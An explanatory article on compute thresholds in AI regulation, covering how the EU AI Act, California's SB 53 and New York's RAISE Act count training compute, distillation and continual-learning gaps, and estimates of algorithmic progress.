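# Compute thresholds and AI systems that learn efficiently or keep learning after release

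## How rules choose which AI systems to oversee

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model. Lawmakers use training computation as a stand-in for how powerful the model is likely to be. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. Its developer must then test it, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

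Compute thresholds suit AI systems that are finished after one enormous training run and can be tested before release. They poorly suit systems that become highly capable with little training compute, and systems that keep learning after release, so that their abilities come to differ from those that testers measured. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether threshold rules would miss such systems, and part of the disagreement is about how AI models are made.

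### From training to use

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers plus the code that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets these numbers, which are called weights or parameters. In the main stage, pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's prediction errors. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

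After pre-training, developers post-train the model by fine-tuning it on narrower sets of examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalizes bad ones. In 2024, fine-tuning typically took around 1% as much computation as pre-training, but post-training has since come to require a lot of computation.

At release, the developer usually wraps the model in a product with a chat window, filters and access to tools, and either runs it for customers or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Running the trained model to answer a question or do a task is called inference. A single answer takes very little computation compared with the training run, but answers for hundreds of millions of users can together take more. Developers can also use more computation for each answer. "Reasoning" models, for example, write out intermediate steps before they reply, which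 helps a good deal with hard problems in mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 gains in ability had come increasingly from post-training and from computation during inference, rather than from larger models alone.

Inference normally doesn't change a model's weights. When a chatbot seems to remember a user's name from last week, the product has stored a note and given it back to the model as text. Networks that learn new things tend to overwrite old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, give this as the reason current language models are largely static. A model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights, so careless updating could erase that too. Fixed weights also keep product versions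 consistent. Anthropic, for example, states in its documentation that it does not update the weights behind an existing model name and that it releases improved versions under new names.

### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications, used to train a model. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with it, measures how fast a chip works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running at that speed for a week would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of them. In practice, chips run well below full speed, so it would take more.

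Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For most large language models a simple estimate will do:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter that training uses on each token. The forward pass, in which the network makes a prediction, uses about 2. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight, uses twice as many, or about 4, according to *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for studying how models scale. The estimate holds for "dense" models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token.

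The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

A second way to calculate the same quantity is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The Commission applies this method to an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With the chips running at half their top speed of 300 trillion operations a second, the total is about 10²³ FLOP. This method doesn't require knowing the model's design, which helps outsiders check a developer's figure.

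Neither calculation accounts for how good the training method was, so an efficient run and a wasteful one of the same size get the same number. Both calculations also leave out anything that happens at inference.

### Why regulators chose training compute

The most important reason is that training compute has tracked capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which models trained with more compute have lower loss, a measure of how far their predictions miss. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and a more capable model is more useful to criminals, while everyone else relies on it more widely. The argument depends on three correlations (compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk), and Heim and Koessler, who make the fullest case for thresholds, concede that all three are loose. They call compute "a very crude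 proxy" for risk but defend it because of its other properties.

One of those is timing. Testing what a model can do requires the model itself, but its training compute can be estimated from the plan for the training run. Developers plan large runs carefully because they cost millions of dollars. A company that knows in advance that it will cross a threshold can guard the weights against theft during training, and a regulator can learn about the model before it exists.

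Training compute also combines a model's size and the amount of data used to train it in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The European Commission gave this reason for using compute to decide which models count as general-purpose, though it too called compute an "imperfect proxy" and left itself room to change the approach.

In principle, outsiders can check the compute figure. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared rules in three jurisdictions and found that all three rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

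Compute thresholds also discourage evasion. A developer who wants to stay out of scope could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities and lose nothing, but using less training compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Training compute tracks spending, too. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a 10²⁵-operation training run cost about $7 million, and those for a 10²⁶ run about $70 million. These estimates assume rather optimistic rental prices and leave out staff and earlier experiments. A threshold at that level does not cover universities and most start-ups, although falling chip prices let more of them reach it each year.

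Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as an "initial filter". Exceeding the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and require the developer to examine it. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Other fields use similar filters. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, without claiming that platforms become dangerous at exactly that number. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reaches much the same view as Heim and Koessler. But researchers disagree. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites some who would avoid compute thresholds altogether because they consider them poor proxies for risk, and others who would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

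### What tests before release are for

When rules use compute to select models for closer scrutiny, that scrutiny is mostly pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model's abilities and behaviour before customers can use it. Testers ask the model fixed sets of questions, give it long tasks to carry out with tools, and try to provoke it into doing what it should refuse to do (red-teaming). The results help determine what safeguards a model needs. In 2025, for example, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

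The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sets out the logic of testing a model before release. A government institute receives the model from the developer, tests it, and writes a report on it. The model is then released to the public or withheld. The report is useful to the public because the released model is the same one the institute tested. If the developer later retrains the model, that produces a new version, which testers can evaluate afresh.

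*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes the same assumption from the testers' side. Testers usually take a model to give the same spread of answers to the same input, no matter who asks or when, so one round of tests covers every copy in use. Even with a frozen model, good or bad results in the laboratory don't reliably predict what happens outside it, but the model at least stays the same after testing.

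### The scope gap and the timing gap

A powerful system can escape this arrangement in two ways, and they call for different remedies.

In a *scope gap*, no rule ever covers the system. Suppose a large company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the formula above, this takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore requires the company to notify the regulator and to test, among other things, how well the model answers questions about chemical weapons. A year later, a start-up called Larch finds a better training method and trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Larch's model answers questions about chemical weapons just as well, but Larch doesn't have to notify the regulator because its training compute is below the threshold.

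In a *timing gap*, a rule covers the system, but the version in use is no longer the one that testers examined. For example, a company might build an assistant for network administrators that is well above the compute threshold. In March, testers find that it cannot break into a properly defended network, and the company releases it. Every night, the product adjusts its own weights based on corrections from customers, many of whom are security specialists who attack their own systems for a living. By September, the assistant can break into a properly defended network. Nobody has broken any rule about testing before release, but the only report on file describes the March version.

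Lowering the threshold would bring Larch's model into scope. It would not help with the assistant, which was in scope from the start. Somebody would have to test the assistant again or limit what it may learn. One product could also have both problems, if its model was small, fell far below the threshold and kept improving in use.

### The argument in four steps

Put as an argument, the worry about compute thresholds runs as follows.

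1. Rules select AI systems by their training compute and check them around the time of release.
2. Some systems could gain dangerous capabilities with little counted compute, or after the check.
3. The rules' other provisions would not catch those systems in time.
4. So oversight would miss them.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold regimes, found that all of them impose duties based on training compute and none based on inference compute. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Act relies largely on reporting before a product reaches the market. However, the European Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, and the EU's code of practice for developers requires some monitoring after release.

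The two claims in premise (2) rest on rather different evidence. Hardly anyone denies that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but people disagree about how fast this happens. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold. *Beyond Training*, by contrast, describes ways developers could already stay under the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or using more compute at inference. Learning after release is more speculative. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) takes the legal problem seriously but accepts that continual learning "may never happen", or may turn out to be benign. He also mentions that the coding company Cursor updates one of its models several times a day, so at least frequent updating is already a commercial practice.

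The words "in time" matter a great deal in (3). The AI Act requires developers to keep their risk assessments and documentation up to date, but according to *Regulating AI Agents* they can generally do so with periodic reports, from which a regulator may learn little about what a system is doing now. The power to designate a model below the threshold has a similar weakness, because the Commission must first learn that the model exists and what it can do. A defender of the Act could reply that a dangerously capable model on public sale is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

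Step (4) follows only if the systems that satisfy (2) are the same ones that the provisions in (3) miss. Even then, concluding that thresholds are a bad idea would take further argument. Goemans and colleagues think that a model's training explains less and less of what the finished system can do, but they want to keep the present kind of oversight and add other kinds. *Beyond Training* also favors keeping thresholds as a first screen for new models, but says they do not amount to a way of governing what happens after training.

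## What the laws count as training compute

Whether a model can become dangerous with "little counted compute" depends on what a law counts. The formula 6 × P × D gives the operations in a single training run. Developing a model usually takes several runs, as well as failed experiments, training text written by other models, and smaller models that grade its answers. Anyone who sets a threshold has to decide which of these to count. The EU has written detailed rules on this, while American lawmakers have mostly written only a sentence or two.

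### The two European thresholds

The EU uses two training compute thresholds. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose". It comes from the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, not from the AI Act itself. The guidelines describe how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind the courts. Under them, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or make images or video from a written description.

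The Commission started from a passage in the Act about models with at least a billion parameters, and calculated how much compute had been used to train eight widely used models of roughly that size. The results ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Within this group, a model's size was a poor predictor of its training compute. A model with 600 million parameters was above the threshold because its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while the model from the earlier example, with 3.8 billion parameters, was below it. The Commission had originally proposed a different threshold, but changed it after deciding that small models from universities and non-profits were unrepresentative.

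There are exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well, so the basic duties still apply to a model efficient enough to do this with little compute. Its provider (the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market) must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Unless the model is open-source, the provider must also document it for regulators and for companies that build on it.

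The heavier duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official online text of the provision, bases the presumption of systemic risk on a narrower presumption that the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before a large run begins. Providers that expect to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring their compute use, because later training can push a model over it. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once it crosses the threshold or learns that it will. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the figure.

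The provider can contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It might submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is well behind the leading ones. Safeguards will not rebut the presumption, because a model that could help with a cyberattack still has that ability even if a filter blocks its use. The Commission treats such a filter as a way of meeting the duties, not a reason for exemption. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again.

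### The American thresholds

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and designs for general use. The threshold is a strict cut-off, so a developer cannot get a model above it exempted by arguing that the model is harmless, and the state has no power to include a model below it.

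The California count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. If a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. A rule that counted only pre-training would not cover it. This clause will probably matter more each year, because post-training is taking a growing share of training compute.

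The definition does not mention synthetic data, distillation or the models that grade answers during training. A developer could reasonably read "training run" as excluding the computation that produced the training data. A court might disagree, but California has nothing like the Commission's annex to settle the point.

A developer that crosses 10²⁶ has fairly light duties. It must produce a basic transparency report for each new model and report serious safety incidents. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue figure at $100 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators. The bill's sponsors raised the figure and removed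 models below the compute threshold from the bill to address opponents' objections.

The legislators acknowledged this scope gap in the statute's opening findings. They wrote that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments that she and the legislature agreed on brought it close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the same revenue test. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress has not set a threshold. Three proposals to regulate frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act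 and the SAFE AI Act, had not become law by early December 2026.

### What goes into the European total

The European Commission's general principle is that providers should count all the compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. The Act gives pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as examples. This principle applies in full only to the 10²⁵ threshold. Providers count only the operations used directly to change the model's weights for the 10²³ threshold, so the same model can have two different totals.

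Synthetic data is text, images or other material that an AI model produced. If a provider trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly available, it must count the computation used to generate that data, including any samples it discarded. The Commission's example is a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The provider must count the computation for all 100, because it had to generate them all to find the ten. The same reasoning seems to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem, most of them poor, although the Commission does not discuss that case.

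When a developer builds a model from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the new model's total. This applies whether the developer merges two models by averaging their weights or uses an older model's weights as the starting point for a new one. Without this rule, a company could split one large run into several, call each result a new model, and never exceed the threshold.

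The count excludes compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because a developer who collects text from the internet often cannot tell which of it a machine wrote. That reason is reasonable, but the exclusion also means that a company could lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, if it was willing to let competitors use it.

Compute used to test the model, such as in evaluations and red-teaming, does not count either, because testing doesn't make the model more capable. It would also be odd for a safety law to penalize developers for testing.

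The European Commission also leaves out computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are research that leads to more efficient training methods, and failed experiments with synthetic data whose results the developer discards. If a laboratory uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on thousands of small experiments, finds a much better training method, and applies it in one run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only that last run counts. Counting the experiments would be difficult, since most research informs many later models and some of it informs none. But under this rule, a better method lowers a model's count by making the final run smaller, and the compute used to find the method is left out.

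The main model's total also excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models. In reinforcement learning, developers often train a separate reward model to score the main model's answers, or a value function to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going. The Commission's wording excludes only the training of these models, so the compute used to run them may still count under the general principle.

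Providers can also leave out the extra operations from recomputation, a technique for saving memory. During training, a chip normally stores the intermediate results of each forward pass for use in the backward pass. It can instead delete them and calculate them again when they are needed. Doing this throughout means repeating roughly the whole forward pass, which adds about a third to the operations. A provider that estimates its total from chip-hours would have to subtract these extra operations, while the formula 6 × P × D already leaves them out.

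The laws give every counted operation the same weight, whatever its numerical precision. Chips can run faster by using shorter, less exact numbers, and many developers train this way to save money. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers might make a training run much cheaper without changing its operation count, so the FLOP total is only loosely related to a developer's electricity bill.

Finally, the estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so it could be over the threshold even though it reported in good faith. The margin is generous, but a stricter one might not be realistic. The simple formula overstates the total for models that are not dense. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's own research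 centre, describes how hard it is to estimate compute for complex designs and the need for standard methods. It also discusses the harder problem of how a regulator could verify undeclared training runs.

### Distillation, with numbers

Distillation is the exclusion that matters most for the scope gap. In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to imitate them. In another, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. These probabilities carry more information than the answer alone because they also show which wrong answers were nearly right.

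The large company's model in the earlier example has 200 billion parameters and took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Suppose that this time the start-up Larch finds no new training method. It pre-trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Then it pays the large company for 500 billion tokens of worked answers to science questions, written by the large company's model, and trains its own model on the best fifth. Larch's model ends up about as good as the large company's at chemistry, though worse at most other things.

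| Step | Calculation | FLOP | In Larch's total? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 20 billion × 5 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Generating the answers | 2 × 200 billion × 500 billion | 2 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Training the student on the best fifth | 6 × 20 billion × 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | Yes |
| **Counted total** | | **8.1 × 10²³** | |

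(Generating text takes only the forward pass, hence the 2 in place of the 6.)

Larch's total is about a twelfth of the EU threshold. If the teacher's training counted, the total would be 2.5 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold. The rule on discarded samples makes a small difference. Without it, generating the answers would add 4 × 10²² instead of 2 × 10²³. If the answers had been publicly available, they would have added nothing.

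Larch would also have trouble with this calculation because it requires the teacher's parameter count, which companies that sell access to their models often keep secret. Larch would have to guess and hope to be within 30%.

If Larch instead starts from the teacher's weights, for instance by cutting out the parts that matter least and retraining the rest, then in principle the whole 2.4 × 10²⁵ counts toward the model's total, although a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model may spare Larch the duties. So the teacher's compute counts when a developer copies its weights, but mostly doesn't when the developer trains on its answers. It is hard to see why this difference should matter for risk, since a student model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is no safer for having learned it by imitation.

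The European Commission gives no reason for leaving out the teacher's training compute, but there are decent ones. If it counted, every student of a large model would exceed the threshold, even a tiny one that runs on a phone and does little more than summarize emails. Its provider would have to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption. Many developers also train on a mixture of answers from several teachers, and it isn't obvious how much of each teacher's compute to attribute to the student. The exclusion keeps the count manageable, but it is an exception to the Commission's own principle, since the teacher's training clearly contributed to what the student can do.

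The exclusion may matter less when a company distills its own model. The Commission takes a broad view of what counts as "a model" and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that blur the boundary between models. It treats what a provider does with a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and the provider's duties continue. A small version that a large company derives from its own flagship might therefore fall under the flagship's obligations. This is less clear if the small version had a large pre-training run of its own, as Larch's did. None of this applies to Larch, which is a different company from the flagship's provider.

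New York legislators tried another solution in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, before the governor's amendments. It treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Larch would probably have fallen below that threshold, because its whole project comes to less than $1 million of chip time at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed. The rule also applied only to students of frontier models, and the teacher here is far below 10²⁶ operations. Under California's law, neither the teacher nor the student is a frontier model.

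### How the numbers can change

The European threshold is the easier one to change. Article 51 says the European Commission "shall" amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and the Commission's *General FAQ* also says it "must" do so. The Commission would use a delegated act, which lets it change details of a law without sending the whole law back through the legislature, although the European Parliament or the member states can block it. The Commission says it could change the number or add further thresholds.

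Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 a review of the threshold appeared on an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The criteria for systemic risk were among the items the Commission had moved down the list.

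The review had produced no new threshold by the summer. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although he expected dozens of models to exceed the current threshold within months. The consolidated text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's other amendments, still has the 10²⁵ threshold, which dates from 2023. That threshold was therefore in place when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules with fines on 2 August. The lawyer Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests on 24 August.

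It isn't obvious whether the compute threshold should be raised or lowered. One reason to lower it is that a given level of ability takes less compute as methods improve. But as companies train larger models, more of them exceed the threshold without being anywhere near the most capable, which supports raising it. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also tends to support raising it, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. The European Commission has confirmed that the level of ability it has in mind is not fixed and will change as models improve.

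This is a problem for anyone worried about particular dangers. Suppose the best model of 2026 can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, and by 2028 a hundred cheaper models can do the same. The leading models will be more capable by then, so none of the hundred will have high-impact capabilities in the Act's sense. Yet each will be as dangerous as the 2026 model, and there will be many more of them. If the Commission raised the threshold to keep up with the state of the art, it would be following Article 51 but widening the scope gap. An extra threshold could help, as could the Commission's power to designate a model for its impact, but neither would come into play automatically.

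The European Commission can change the counting rules more easily than the threshold because they are guidelines, which it can revise without a delegated act. It has warned that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. If it decided that distillation was a serious loophole, it could start counting part of the teacher model's training fairly quickly. A provider who objected could go to court, and the Court of Justice of the EU would have the final say on what the Act means.

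In California, only the legislature can change the number. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed this power to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The state's Department of Technology must instead review the definitions every year and recommend changes. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

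The statute also gives the department criteria for a definition. Developers should be able to work out whether they are covered, if possible before they start training, and the test should be simple and verifiable by outsiders. These criteria favor compute over most other measures. A department that follows them may well suggest a different number of operations, but it is unlikely to suggest a measure other than compute.

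## Getting more capability from less training

A compute threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it, while the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. The faster that amount falls, the sooner the threshold goes out of date. Recent estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of about 1.6 to a factor of about 60, largely because researchers have measured different things.

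### Saving data and saving compute

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. Compute efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given number of operations. People are far more sample-efficient than language models. A university student has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, while one small model in the European Commission's survey was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

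Only compute efficiency lets a capable model stay under a compute threshold; data efficiency alone is not enough. In the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, halving the data D halves the compute C, but D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. A developer who is short of data can train on the same text many times, and each pass adds to the compute.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how well models can learn from 200 million tokens of text with no limit on compute. They expected developers to run short of text before compute, because compute for pre-training grows about fourfold a year and the supply of web text by only about 3%. Repeating the text or enlarging the model helped at first, but then the models overfitted, meaning they matched their training text too closely and got worse at predicting new text. Much stronger weight decay,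 a setting that pulls weights toward zero during training, fixed this. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one.

They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such a group is called an ensemble. Its members start from different random weights and see the text in a different order, so they pick up somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, did as well as the standard method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. (The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models.)

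Training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 80 times what one of its models needs for a single pass over the text. Under the paper's rule for ensembles, each model of this size makes 16 passes, so the total for five models is 6 × 1.4 billion × 200 million × 16 × 5. These were small experiments, but the approach also worked on an existing model with 3 billion parameters. After further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematics, ensembles of this model beat a single copy trained on 73 billion. A later paper, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), looks for the best way to train when compute is limited as well as data.

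A company that used these methods would be more likely to cross a compute threshold, because every extra pass adds to its compute total. Sample efficiency matters more for the timing gap, since a system that keeps learning after release may get only a few examples of anything new.

### Effective compute

Researchers often express better methods as an equivalent increase in compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some baseline year. Suppose 2026 methods need a fifth of the compute that 2024 methods needed for the same result. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 then has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 terms, but only the 10²⁵ FLOP counts toward a compute threshold.

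*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. Only better chips and higher spending increase the number of operations in a training run, so nearly half of the estimated growth, on a logarithmic scale, isn't included in the FLOP count.

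The usual name for this missing part is algorithmic progress, although it normally includes better training data as well.

### How researchers estimated the rate

The figure that people quote most often comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a standard scaling law:

L = E + A / Pᵅ + B / Dᵝ

L is the model's loss, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove. The other two terms shrink as the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D grow. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. Ho and his co-authors also assumed that better methods make each parameter and token worth more every year, at a steady exponential rate. They then estimated the rates that best fit the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text.

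Compute is proportional to P × D, so the two growth rates add. For example, if better methods doubled the value of a parameter and the value of a token every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. The compute needed to reach a given loss was estimated to halve every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly untrue. Ho discussed this in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI. He reported Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, and called the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

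The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They defined the gain from a new method as f(C), where the new method needs only C / f(C) operations to match the old method's result at C operations. If f(C) is 10 at every scale, the new method always saves 90%. If f(C) rises with C, large developers save a larger proportion than small ones.

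The researchers took a modern language model, swapped its newer components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components made little difference. Together, all the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more compute-efficient at small scale. These included the change from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for changes they did not test, the researchers estimated a total gain of less than 100 times. Ho's paper had implied a gain of about 22,000 times for the same period.

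Scale explains most of the difference. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with the size of the training run, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one, and reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023 budgets. Another 3.7-fold came from a correction in 2022, when developers learned that their models were too large for the amount of text they used. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than hardware did.

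These figures are shaky too. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 depend on extrapolating a trend by a factor of ten thousand or more. The study also leaves out reasoning models and most improvements in data.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the physicist Steven Byrnes illustrates how scale-dependence affects the older estimates. He imagines that Transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at the scale of 2018, and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. If developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, the older method would still show a tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025, even though reproducing a 2018 Transformer would take exactly as much compute as before. This is reassuring for a threshold, because part of the measured progress could not have helped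 a developer reach an old level of ability with a smaller run.

By contrast, a small developer can use better data as easily as a large one. Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73. Byrnes roughly guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the chips better, and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations. Together, by his estimate, they reduced it 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year, with data contributing more than algorithms.

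Some of the better data comes from larger models. In an early case of distillation that Epoch AI describes, a small model kept 97% of its larger teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Part of this saving comes from not counting the compute used for the teacher.

### The newest estimates, and what they imply

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Reducing the compute needed to 10²⁵ FLOP takes log₂(10), or about 3.32, halvings. If each halving takes 8 months, 10²⁵ FLOP will be enough after about 27 months.

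More recent work gives a wide range of rates. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on one scale of ability using their results on 38 tests, even though few had taken the same tests. They wrote a model's ability as k × log(training compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models within each generation of Meta's Llama family, which share a training recipe but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor depends heavily on k. The value from one generation of Llama gives a factor of 4, the value from another gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

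*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the models that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any before them. A weighted average over the levels suggests that the compute needed falls by a factor of 60 per year, but the median is only 16. This method is very sensitive to single models. As Epoch AI points out, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Projected over a year, that would be a factor of more than 200 million. A reader who replied to the paper online thought that 60 was too high, but that the traditional estimate of 3 was too low because that estimate ignores distillation and post-training.

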